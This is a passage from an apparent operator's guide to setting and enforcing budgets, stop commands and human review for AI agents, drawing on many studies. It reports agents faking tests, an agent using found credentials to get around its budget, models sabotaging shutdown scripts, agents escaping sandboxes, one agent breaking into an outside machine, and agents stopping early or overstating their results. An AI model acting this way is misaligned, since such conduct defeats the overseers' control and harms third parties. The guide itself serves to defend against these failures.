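An agent with a total budget of 60 steps can make one long attempt or three short attempts cut off at 20 steps each. If every run finishes at step 30, the short attempts always fail and the long one always succeeds. If instead each run has a 30% chance of finishing within 20 steps and otherwise never finishes, at least one of the three short attempts succeeds 66% of the time, while the long one succeeds only 30% of the time. No single cut-off is best for every task, because restarting helps when the chance of finishing falls as a run goes on and hurts when a run needs many steps before it can finish.

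With constant hazards, restarting has no benefit or drawback, including for safety. Bouke's formula for harm divided by the matching formula for completion equals *e*/*s*, whatever the budget. In the feasible example, this ratio is one out-of-scope effect per 100 completed tasks, whether the agent works in runs of 38 steps or 200. A short limit therefore reduces harm only if some tasks are never restarted or if a person reviews the work between runs, as with a renewed budget.

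In practice, restarting a run usually works less well than letting it continue. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded coding runs to calculate what would have happened if an operator had stopped some of them early and restarted them within the same total budget. Letting the runs continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings. In one set of runs with a total budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46.2% of the tasks, while stopping the less promising half at 20,000 tokens and restarting them solved 41.5%.

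The operator in that example would have gained little from choosing more carefully. After 20,000 tokens, none of the prediction methods did better than chance at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts at a task also tended to end the same way, as METR found with GPT-5.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a more successful rule is to restart an agent when it quits early. This raised scores by 4.4 points out of 100 on one benchmark and 3.5 on another, by using budget that the agent had left unspent. The rule is risky for an overseer because, if the agent quit because the task was impossible, restarting it cancels a safe stop. In the worked example, an operator who always restarted the agent when it quit early would raise the risk over 200 steps from 2.5% to 3.9%. The harness should restart an agent only if it can distinguish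 a premature finish from a report that the agent is blocked.

#### When the work needs more than the risk allows

A task can easily require more steps than the tolerance allows. Suppose repairing the invoicing program is feasible but needs a budget of 120 steps for an acceptable chance of success. With the hazards in the example, the tolerance allows only 38. To permit 120 steps, the operator would have to lower *e* by about a third, from 0.0002 to 0.00013. To be equally safe if the repair is impossible and the agent never stops, the operator would have to lower *e* to about 0.00004, a fifth of its original value.

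Tighter permissions might achieve the first reduction in an afternoon. If they can't achieve the second, giving the agent a reliable way to stop or a smaller task with fewer steps would narrow the gap. The operator can also assign the repair to a person. Bhati warns against paying an engineer to do repetitive, easily checked work that an agent could do safely, but also against giving an agent work whose failure would spread widely. Work on a billing system that many customers depend on may well belong in the second group.

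## How agents behave when they know the limit

An agent that knows its limit can plan its work to fit, but it may also hurry, give up, cheat or look for computation that isn't counted toward the limit. An operator can keep the limit hidden, state it once in the instructions, or have the harness show how much remains after every step. The harness enforces the limit in all three cases.

Few experiments test this choice directly. Most of the evidence comes from runs under a single budget, which show what agents do but not whether knowing the limit made them do it.

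### What a running balance changes

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that could see their remaining budget with agents that couldn't. The agents answered hard questions using a search engine and a tool for opening web pages, with at most 100 calls to each. After every call, the harness showed the first group how many calls they had used and how many they had left. Across three models and three sets of questions, the agents with this display were more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The agents with the display also received advice on how to use their tools at different budget levels, so the display alone may not explain the improvement.

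The display helped about as much as a tenfold increase in the budget. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions:

| Balance shown | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without a display of its budget, an agent allowed 100 searches used about 14, then stopped because it believed it had an answer or was stuck. Accuracy kept rising with larger budgets when the agent had the display, but eventually levelled off when it didn't.

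Using more of its allowance helps an agent get work done, but it is less clearly good for oversight because it gives the agent more chances to do harm. At the same cap of ten calls, the agent with the display searched more and cost about 30% more. The wording may have contributed, because the display told the agent to make the best use of its resources. An overseer who set the budget with the quick estimate, the tolerated risk divided by the hazard per step, has already assumed that the agent will use every step. That estimate still holds unless the display also raises the hazard per step, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

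### Recognising failure too late

A running balance is useful only if the agent can judge how much more it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They first recorded agents working without a budget limit. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say that the task had become impossible.

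In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models' estimates of how much more budget they would need were too low more often than too high. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at the estimates.

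The predictions are still useful, because a prediction of "impossible" is usually right. Suppose half of all runs fail, and partway through, the model predicts "impossible" in 30% of the runs that will fail and 5% of those that will succeed. A run with that prediction has an 86% chance of failing. If the model instead predicts that it can finish, the chance of failure falls only from 50% to 42%. An operator should therefore act on a prediction of "impossible", but should not renew a budget because the model predicts that it can finish.

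Lin and colleagues calculated that having the harness end each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. It would have saved almost no tokens on the search questions, where most runs ended before the models recognised a failure.

These figures come from replays, so no agent acted on its own estimate. The calculation also leaves out the tokens used by asking at every turn. And an agent that has to manage a visible budget might make different predictions, or have a reason to be optimistic if answering "no" ends its run.

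Training can improve a model's judgement of whether it can finish a task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, initially judged whether it could finish a puzzle with 25.5% accuracy, which rose to about 90% after it learned from examples. Its estimates of the resources it still needed remained poor. Even after further training, its ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

### Stopping too early

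Some agents have the opposite problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for computing hardware. The agents could check all three balances at any time and were encouraged to use what was left.

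Both runs ended with less than half the $3,000 spent. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't know how much they could do in an hour. Models learn mostly from human writing, in which revising a paper takes days, but an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If this is right, a clock deadline may be less informative to an agent than a count of remaining steps.

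In a rerun of one project, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, and began testing its main candidate on a larger scale only after spending most of the money. However, the harness restarted this agent whenever it stopped early, so the contrast doesn't show that the two models pace themselves differently on their own.

Each project ran under a fixed budget, so neither can show whether the agents would have worked differently with a larger or smaller one. More time might not have helped. The reviewers objected mainly to poor choices of data and experiments, and the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach.

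An agent can also stop early without knowing its limit. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 long software projects with time limits of two to ten hours, but didn't tell them the limits. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Near the end of the agent's time, its compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests. The agent knew about the two failures but submitted the compiler as final.

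Hiding the limit from agents also has drawbacks. Of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, 165 were agents that ran out of time without a clean submission, and only 40 were agents that quit early. Some of the 165 might have submitted a smaller working program if they had known the time limit, but nobody has tested this on these projects.

Stopping with unused budget can be safe, but it becomes dangerous if unfinished work is treated as finished. The harness should therefore record the agent's stated reason for stopping as well as how much budget it had left.

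### Spending a scarce budget on the wrong things

When an agent can't check everything, it may leave out the most important check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes from earlier work and let them read the original records behind some of the notes before making a business decision. One note warned against repeating a certain discount. A newer record had withdrawn that warning, but an agent could learn this only by using one of its checks on that note. Nakayashiki varied the number of checks:

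| Checks allowed | Agents that checked the critical note | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With one or two checks, the agents did worse than they would have by choosing at random. They mostly chose to check notes other than the outdated warning. In the first experiment, all 32 agents that did check the warning saw the newer record and made the decision it supported.

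In a related test with two checks, Nakayashiki largely fixed this by adding one sentence that told the agents to prioritize notes stating a limit on one of the options. The agents then checked the critical note 99.7% of the time, and correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to 150 out of 150. Telling agents to check the oldest notes first had no such effect. So an operator who tightens a budget should also say which checks come first, at least when a few matter much more than the rest.

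The test was favourable to the rule, because the outdated warning concerned the option that tempted the agents. The warning also made the agents too cautious. Overseers will usually worry more about a rule that has become stricter since the agent's notes were written, and the study didn't test that case.

Agents also divide a budget poorly between tasks. Wang and colleagues gave models six problems to solve under one shared budget, set at 20% or 80% of what each model normally used, and showed the agents with tools a running balance. They also calculated the best division of the same budget from each model's results when it attempted the problems one at a time. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. It relied on knowing in advance how much each problem would need, so no real agent could be expected to match it.

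The main cause of failure changed with the size of the budget. Under the tight budget, when agents with tools missed problems that the best division of the budget would have solved, it was usually because they had spent too much on other problems. This explained 66% of such misses for GPT-5.5. Under the looser budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was that the agent made some progress and then stopped. A larger budget may help agents that ran short but do little for those that stopped on their own.

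Wang and colleagues tested two simple rules. The first made the agent try every problem briefly before returning to any of them, and the second also limited repeated checks. At least one of the rules raised the average score in six of nine cases. On programming problems, the first rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.6 solved out of six to 4.1, probably because the agent could run its code and quickly see which problems were worth more work. On abstract puzzles, the same rule lowered another model's average from 1.2 to 0.5. Every agent with tools could see its remaining budget, so the study shows that the display wasn't enough, but not how much it helped.

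### Rushing, cheating and breaking rules

An agent that skips a test to save time is rushing but still trying to do the task, while one that fakes the test result is cheating. More time might reduce rushing but wouldn't necessarily affect cheating. Kirgis and colleagues saw plenty of hasty work but found no significant cheating. Their agents even gave up attractive claims once the evidence contradicted them.

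In SWE-Marathon, 13.8% of 1,300 runs included at least one attempt to exploit the tests or the environment, and 10.2% submitted work containing a clear exploit. The benchmark's safeguards caught all 132 of these submissions. The rate varied by model, from 26% of GPT-5.5's runs to 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

Agents can turn to cheating early in a task, not only near the end when time is short. After about 513 steps, one GPT-5.5 agent stopped adding features to its compiler and wrote code that produced the outputs expected by the visible tests. But another agent, asked to rewrite Kubernetes, a large program, decided after about 25 steps that the honest task was infeasible. It planned to erase the real tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones, just over the 3,000 passes required. Neither agent had been told its time limit. In the second case, the agent's belief that it couldn't finish clearly mattered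 more than how long it had been working.

Attempted exploits also used fewer tokens than honest work, between 5% and 45% as many on the same task. A budget too small for the honest solution may therefore still be large enough for an exploit. For example, if the honest solution needs 10 million tokens, a cap of 5 million rules it out but leaves enough for any exploit in the 5% to 45% range.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a third case, in which the agent understands a rule and breaks it to get the real task done. In one scenario, a company forbids flights, but only a flight would get the user there on time. The paper lists time limits and step budgets among the causes of such conflicts because they can leave too little room for required safety checks. In a preliminary test, longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents break more of their constraints,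 but the test did not vary the deadline.

#### Experiments with deadline pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested time pressure as one of six kinds of pressure. Its simulated agents could complete a task with a safe tool or with a harmful one that the instructions explicitly prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error. The harness then sent increasingly urgent messages, for example about a shortage of time. All six kinds of pressure made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it most often, in 79% of cases under pressure.

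This is good evidence that urgency can make a blocked agent more dangerous, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary deadline, because the agent had no permitted way to succeed. Each new level of pressure also gave the agent up to 12 more turns to pick the harmful tool, so the extra turns may explain some of the increase. Pressure had only a small overall effect in Ying and colleagues' simulated workplaces, where there was always a permitted way to do the job. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that deadlines do the most harm when the agent is also blocked.

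Both experiments used statements about urgency, not a real budget that was running out. An agent may respond to "three steps remaining" quite differently than to a manager's message demanding results.

Time pressure can also make agents' work worse. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites findings that models under time pressure may stop reasoning and answer wrongly, and that agents can do worse at higher effort than at lower effort on tasks with a running clock. In the second case, extra thinking uses up the time the agent needs to act.

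### Whether to disclose the budget

For most work, showing an agent its remaining budget seems the better default. This improved results in the one direct comparison, and it lets the agent finish a smaller task properly instead of being cut off partway through a larger one. Hiding the budget makes more sense if the agent tends to use all of it, or if earlier runs had more violations near the limit. But hiding it can fail, because an agent with access to the harness's settings might find the figure there.

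The wording of a budget message deserves as much care as the limit itself. An instruction to use all available resources encourages longer runs, and a warning that failure is unacceptable adds the kind of pressure that Sehwag and colleagues tested. A developer could more neutrally tell the agent how many steps remain, that it need not use them all, and that it should report unfinished work if it runs out. This wording is easy to try, though nobody has shown that it reduces harm.

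A second model that decides whether the agent's actions are permitted needs no information about the budget, because the number of steps left doesn't change whether an action is in scope. Jiang and Tang explore a similar separation that keeps signs of pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions.

An operator can test whether showing an agent its remaining budget changes its behavior by keeping the cap fixed and showing the balance in only half of the runs. Rare harms take many runs to compare. If violations occur in 1% of runs with the balance hidden and 2% with it shown, the operator needs about 2,300 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Skipped checks are more common and easier to compare, and about 290 runs of each kind would be enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30%.

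### Reserving part of the budget for checks

Agents tend to underestimate what they still need, so an instruction to leave time for testing may not be enough. The harness can hold back part of the budget and release it only when the agent says it has finished or has used up the rest. For the invoicing repair, this could mean 160 steps for the work and 40 for checking it.

When the budget is large, the reserve only slightly lowers the agent's chance of finishing. In the earlier example of a feasible task, where the agent has a 2% chance of finishing at each step, cutting the working budget from 200 steps to 160 lowers the chance of completion from 79% to 78%. If the whole budget is only 38 steps, holding back eight lowers it from 49% to 42%. That may still be worthwhile if an unchecked repair could send customers the wrong invoices.

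The reserve has to cover repairs as well as tests. In the research projects, the agents' automated reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised, but the agents mostly left them unfixed. The operator should decide beforehand whether a failed check leads to another attempt while steps remain or to a report listing the fault. The most important checks should come first in case the reserve runs out.

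### Scoring unfinished work

An operator who tells agents how their work will be scored, or a developer who trains them on the scores, can make cheating more or less attractive. Suppose a finished task scores 1 and an honest, unfinished one scores *u*. Cheating scores 1 if it goes unnoticed and 0 if a check catches it, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating therefore scores 1 − *d* on average, which is better than honest, unfinished work whenever 1 − *d* is greater than *u*. If honest, unfinished work scores 0, cheating has the higher average score unless the checks catch it every time. If it scores 0.6, cheating does so only when the checks catch it less than 40% of the time.

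SWE-Marathon gave the compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests a zero, the same as a run that produced nothing. That rule is defensible for a benchmark but poor for an agent at work, because it gives no credit for stopping and accurately reporting what is missing. An honest report that the work can't be finished should also earn some credit. The research projects offered no such option, which Kirgis and colleagues think may be why one agent, after its early attempts had failed, wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed.

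If partial credit is nearly as high as full credit, agents have less reason to finish and may hand over problems they could have solved. Agents can also cheat to get partial credit. Desai and colleagues note that some runs caught cheating would still have scored well on the share of tests passed. The operator should check for cheating before awarding any credit, and compare the agent's report with its log. An agent that repaired two of three invoicing faults and said so should score higher than one that repaired the same two and claimed to have repaired all three.

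## Making the limit hold and ending the run cleanly

A limit of 200 steps does little if the agent can change the number, pass work to a second agent with 200 steps of its own, or leave a program running after the last step. The overseer has to prevent these workarounds and plan for the limit ending a run partway through a task.

### Where the counter sits

The counter belongs somewhere the agent can send requests to but cannot alter. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that try to improve a smaller AI model, usually with a budget of $500 per run. Each agent works in a container, an isolated workspace with little computing power of its own. To train or test anything, it sends a request to one of five services outside the container, using a key that is valid only for that run. Before acting on a request, the service checks with a central authorization service that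 the key permits it and has money left, and it reports the cost afterwards. The agent can look up its balance, but the record stays outside its workspace. When the money runs out, the services reject any request that costs money and stop any training already in progress.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, gives its customers similar advice in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, which recommends checking the budget before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. It also recommends running the check outside the agent's own loop, so that text that manipulates the agent can't bypass the check. This is a supplier's advice and has no legal force. Its aim is to control costs, but the same mechanism can count steps.

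Even with a check before each request, an agent can overspend by sending several requests at once. Suppose an agent has $10 left and submits five test jobs together, each costing $8. If the authorization service records a cost only when a job finishes, all five pass the check and the agent spends $40. To prevent this, the service can set aside the maximum cost of each job before it starts and return whatever the job doesn't use. The first job would then reserve $8, and the other four would fail the check.

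The counter may also break. Meng and colleagues describe their budget control as "fail-closed", which normally means that a system refuses a request it cannot check. The opposite design lets the agent keep working through a fault, but with no limit until the fault ends.

### Work that escapes the count

One agent in RSIGym, running on Claude Opus 5, bypassed its budget without altering the counter. The $500 budget covered only the five services. Meng and colleagues paid for the agent's own reasoning through a separate account, whose credentials the agent could access. Shortly after starting, the agent found these credentials and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It compared its balance before and after each request and saw that nothing had been charged. The requests also bypassed the service that restricts which models an agent may use.

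A separate monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run. By then the monitored agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, but the $500 budget would not have stopped it from using far more. The budget records showed an unchanged balance, so they could not have revealed the problem on their own. The monitor caught it by reading the agent's transcript alongside the activity on the services. Meng and colleagues report one such case, compared with 41 runs they kept in their results.

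The simplest remedy is to keep the credentials for the agent's own model in the harness and send every other model call through the metered service. The operator can then compare the supplier's bill with the counter, and a difference means that some usage is not being counted. Blocking unneeded network connections also helps. In an RSIGym run without internet access, an agent tried to direct a test job to an address in its own sandbox, and the network rules blocked the attempt without anyone having to notice it.

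### Sub-agents, retries and background programs

An agent that delegates work can multiply its budget by accident. Suppose an agent with 200 steps has used 50 when it starts three sub-agents, and the harness gives each a copy of the remaining 150. The run can now total 650 steps across the four agents. On an impossible task with the 0.02% hazard used earlier, the risk of an out-of-scope effect rises from 3.9% to about 12%. If the sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the total has no limit.

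AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* warns that a cost ceiling breaks "at the first delegation" unless the parent agent passes on its remaining budget. AWS says the platform doesn't do this automatically, so the developer has to build it in. One set-up AWS describes puts the remaining budget in the sub-agent's instructions. This tells the sub-agent its limit but doesn't enforce it, so the harness also has to count the sub-agent's steps.

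The harness can enforce the total by having all the agents draw on one shared count, which is simple but lets one stuck sub-agent use up everyone's steps. Or it can subtract each sub-agent's allowance from the parent's balance. The parent in the example could give 40 steps to each of the three sub-agents and keep 30, and the harness would return any steps left unused. Clock time needs a different rule because agents working in parallel use the same hours. The harness should give every sub-agent the parent's deadline. Otherwise, if a two-hour run starts a sub-agent after 90 minutes and gives it its own two hours, the work can last three and a half hours.

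Retries should count as new steps, even when the first attempt seems to have failed. For example, an e-mail may have been sent but its confirmation lost, so the retry sends a second one. Restarts cause a larger counting error. With a limit of 200 steps per task, if the harness crashes at step 180 and restarts the count from zero, the agent can take 380 steps on one task. The developer can prevent this by storing the count with the task, outside the program that runs the agent. AWS also recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. With a daily limit of 1,000 steps, faulty restarts could give the agent at most five full task budgets in a day.

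A program that the agent has started can keep running after the agent stops. The harness should run such programs in a container that it can shut down, and count their running time against the budget. Shutting down the container doesn't stop jobs that the agent has scheduled on other machines or sent to outside services. For these, the operator can give each run its own key and cancel it when the run ends, which cuts off access to every service that checks the key.

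AWS suggests slowing agents down as they approach a daily limit. This gives a reviewer more time to read each step, but it doesn't limit the total unless a cut-off follows.

### Resistance to shutdown

Some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism that they could reach. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The models solved simple mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message told them that their next request would run a script that shut them down. Some models sabotaged the script to finish the problems. The highest sabotage rate was still 97% when models were explicitly instructed not to interfere.

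*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), where many operators would put such a rule.

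Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions, because the models were told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs when the user had told it in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 when the instruction made clear that the shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. The clearer instruction also worked every time for o3 and o4-mini. It worked even with an added statement that a newer model would replace the one being shut down.

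Thorstad adds that the study used a single harmless task and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued instead that the models had worked out that a shutdown would get in the way of their goal, and that for now they just give more weight to an explicit order. Training on longer tasks might change that balance, and an operator can't write an order for every case.

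When setting a budget, whether an agent can disable its cut-off matters more than why it would, since even an ambiguous instruction can lead it to do so. The operator should keep the cut-off out of the agent's reach and also tell it that the limit takes priority over finishing the task.

All the models named in these experiments date from 2025, and newer models vary greatly in their tendency to break through barriers. Anthropic simulated tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. An operator therefore can't assume that the next model will respect a limit as well as the last one did.

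### Saving, undoing and reporting

Google DeepMind's team also read Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply at once. The model wrote that it had to finish its task, or at least keep its progress, because it had not yet submitted its answers. When the shutdown came after it had submitted them, it always complied, as did o3 and o4-mini. Giving an agent time to submit its work might therefore remove one reason to resist a limit, though the experiment doesn't quite show this because those models had finished the whole task, not just saved partial work.

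An abrupt cut-off is the easiest ending to enforce, and it gives the agent no further chance to do harm. But it can leave a system worse off than before the run. Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program has to change a tax rule in three files, and the limit stops it after the second. The program may then calculate some invoices by the old rule and some by the new one.

If the agent only gets a warning at step 190, it might use its last ten steps for another attempt at the repair instead of saving its work, undoing the unfinished change and reporting what happened. A reserved allowance prevents this by having the harness withdraw the ordinary tools at step 190, leaving only those for saving a copy, restoring the last working version and submitting a report. These ten steps should count toward the total of 200, since they carry some risk too.

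When an agent reaches its limit, its report should describe the state of the work. If the harness requires a finished answer instead, the agent may invent one. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 889 questions that had no proper answer, for example because they rested on a false premise. Each agent could make up to eight searches. If it used them all without replying, the benchmark recorded the run as exhausted and didn't require an answer.

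| Model | Ran out of searches | Answered as if the question were valid | Declined for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 72.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3% | 46.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.8% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6% | 50.6% | 42.9% |

GPT-5.4 almost never reached the limit, but mostly because it gave an unsupported answer first, so a low rate of exhaustion doesn't show that runs end well. Qwen3.6-27B ran out of searches in more than half of its runs and left the user with nothing. Reserving a few steps might have let it give a useful account of what it had searched for and why the question seemed faulty. When the models declined to answer, they gave the right reason in 84.7% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model. Reports from agents that have been cut off could be less accurate, since those agents hadn't decided to stop.

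Undoing changes is safer when it doesn't depend on the agent. The harness can save a copy of the program before the run, have the agent work on a second copy, and install the result only after it passes its checks. An abrupt cut-off then loses the unfinished work but doesn't damage the live program. A saved copy can't undo an e-mail or a payment, so before the agent starts a batch of either, the harness should check that enough steps remain to finish it. If sending 40 corrected invoices takes 40 steps and the agent has 30 left, it should leave the whole batch for the next run or invoice a smaller group of customers that it can finish.

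The harness should write its own record of why the run ended, the last action and any programs still running. This record exists even if the agent never reports, and if the agent does report, a reviewer can compare its report with the record.

If someone stops a run because they suspect harm, the agent should get no wind-down. Extra steps would give it time to hide what it did or to brief a successor, as the founder of the message board did before the Hugging Face attack. The run will end less cleanly, and the operator will need to have a person clean up.

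### A stop command that works

Many bad endings are avoidable if the agent can stop before it reaches the limit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how much such an exit can help. It changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions had to fail the tests, so any pass meant it had cheated.

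On realistic software repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 66% of tasks under loose instructions. Under stricter instructions to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, the rate fell to 54%. The harness still made agents continue for a fixed number of turns, so an agent couldn't end its run early. Zhong and colleagues then added an option to flag the task for a person, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. On ordinary tasks, the option lowered the success rate only slightly.

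The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Bouke also points out that the published rates don't show how the option worked. Agents may have stopped before they would have cheated, or the option may have made them less inclined to try. Either would help an overseer, but the second would also make the remaining steps safer.

A stop command doesn't help an agent that fails to recognize it is stuck. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, agents were told to judge first whether a task was possible and to reply "STOP" if a necessary tool was missing, but they often carried on with impossible tasks anyway. Using one model to plan and another to carry out the plan reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. A separate feasibility check before the run starts may therefore prevent more wasted and risky steps than a better stop command.

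The harness can also call for a person when the agent doesn't. In one mode of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a second model can refuse the agent's actions, and the tool asks the user what to do after three refusals in a row. Anthropic replayed the transcript of an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking test. The second model would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, so the tool would probably have asked the user early on.

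#### The abort that failed

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to give up eight times shows what can happen when an agent has a way to end its run but it doesn't work. According to Anthropic, the model was doing a hacking exercise and accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible.

After the misconfigured abort command failed, the model looked for other ways to reach the target. It found a route to the internet, which the exercise was supposed to block, and entered an outside organisation's machine, believing it was part of the exercise. There it found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The session ended only when its token budget ran out, and that budget was far too large to prevent the intrusion.

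Bouke's model separates an agent's attempts to stop from the stops the harness carries out. If the harness ignores every attempt, the chance of a safe stop is zero, however willing the agent is. Of the 22 incident reports Bouke audited, only one recorded whether the agent had a way to stop, and it did so because the stop command had failed. The other 21 don't show how many agents had no way to stop.

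### Granting more time

If an operator renews every budget automatically, the budget no longer limits the run. Most of the extensions also go to runs that are unlikely to finish the task. In the earlier example, where one task in ten is impossible and the agent never gives up on those, about 95% of the runs that reach step 200 are on impossible tasks, so extending them all adds risk but very little finished work.

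A larger budget may not help much even when the task is feasible. Meng and colleagues reran four of their projects with $1,000 instead of $500. Three scored higher, but two of those gained less than three percentage points. In the fourth, the agent spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower. With only one run at each budget, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

A run should be extended only by someone who is accountable for the harm it could do and can see the log. Neither the agent nor a parent agent should be able to extend it, though a parent can pass on steps from its own remaining budget. For risky work, the decision also shouldn't go to a person who mainly wants the job finished. A request for more steps or time should state what the agent has completed, what remains and why the first estimate was wrong. The agent's own forecast that it can finish should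 carry little weight, because models tend to predict success until very late in a failing run.

AWS recommends checkpoints after an agent makes its plan, after it gathers information and after each major phase. The harness saves the agent's state at each checkpoint so that the agent can resume without repeating work. Before deployment, the operator should write down the maximum duration, the token budget, the memory allowance, what counts as success and what should end the run early.

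AWS's advice treats a limit that no run reaches as a sign that the operator should loosen it. This suits cost control better than safety. A safety limit may exist for one run in a thousand, so a month without reaching it is no reason to raise it.

Two further rules keep extensions from becoming automatic. Every extension should count toward a fixed maximum for the whole task, which only a new risk assessment can raise. If nobody answers an extension request, the run should stay paused, with its background programs stopped and its key suspended. An operator who treats silence as approval will grant the most extensions at night and on holidays, when nobody is watching.

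### Testing a limit before relying on it

An operator can test most of this in an afternoon, using a copy of the real environment in which the agent can do no harm. The tests use instructions that would take the agent past the limit if the limit failed.

1. Set a limit of five steps and ask the agent to create numbered files, one per step, without end. Look in the folder itself for a sixth file instead of trusting the harness's log.
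2. Set a one-minute time limit and have the agent run a command that takes ten minutes. Measure how late the cut-off comes.
3. Have the agent start three sub-agents near the end of its budget and send several requests at once. Add up everything they did and compare it with the original limit.
4. Crash the harness halfway through a run and restart it. The count should continue from where it was.
5. Have the agent start a background program that writes the time to a file every few seconds, and schedule another for an hour later. Neither should write anything after the run has ended.
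6. Disconnect the counter. The agent's next action should fail.
7. Try every credential in the agent's workspace and check that the counter registers each use.
8. Use the stop command from inside a run, then stop another run from outside. This test would probably have exposed the fault that trapped Claude Opus 4.6.
9. Cut off a run halfway through a change to three files. Ask a colleague who didn't watch it to work out from the records what happened and restore the working version.
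10. Request an extension and leave it unanswered overnight. The run should still be paused in the morning.

The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the harness, the tools or the model, because a new tool may bring its own credentials and a new model may find a route that the old one never tried.

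## Placing human review between budgets

At a checkpoint, one budget ends and a reviewer decides whether to grant another. If the agent repairing the invoicing program must pause after every 40 steps, its 200-step budget becomes five budgets of 40, and the reviewer decides whether to grant each of the last four. Smaller budgets let the agent do less before someone checks its work, but they require more reviews, so the overseer has to weigh the effort of reviewing against the damage a mistake could do before it is found.

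### How often to review

Suppose a review costs *c* hours of a person's time, the agent makes errors at a rate of λ per hour, and each hour of work built on an error costs *D* hours to put right. Reviews take place every *T* hours. An error is equally likely at any moment between two reviews, so the agent works for an average of *T*/2 hours before the next review catches it. For each hour the agent works,

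cost = *c*/*T* + λ*DT*/2

The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the cost of late discovery. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2*c*/(λ*D*))

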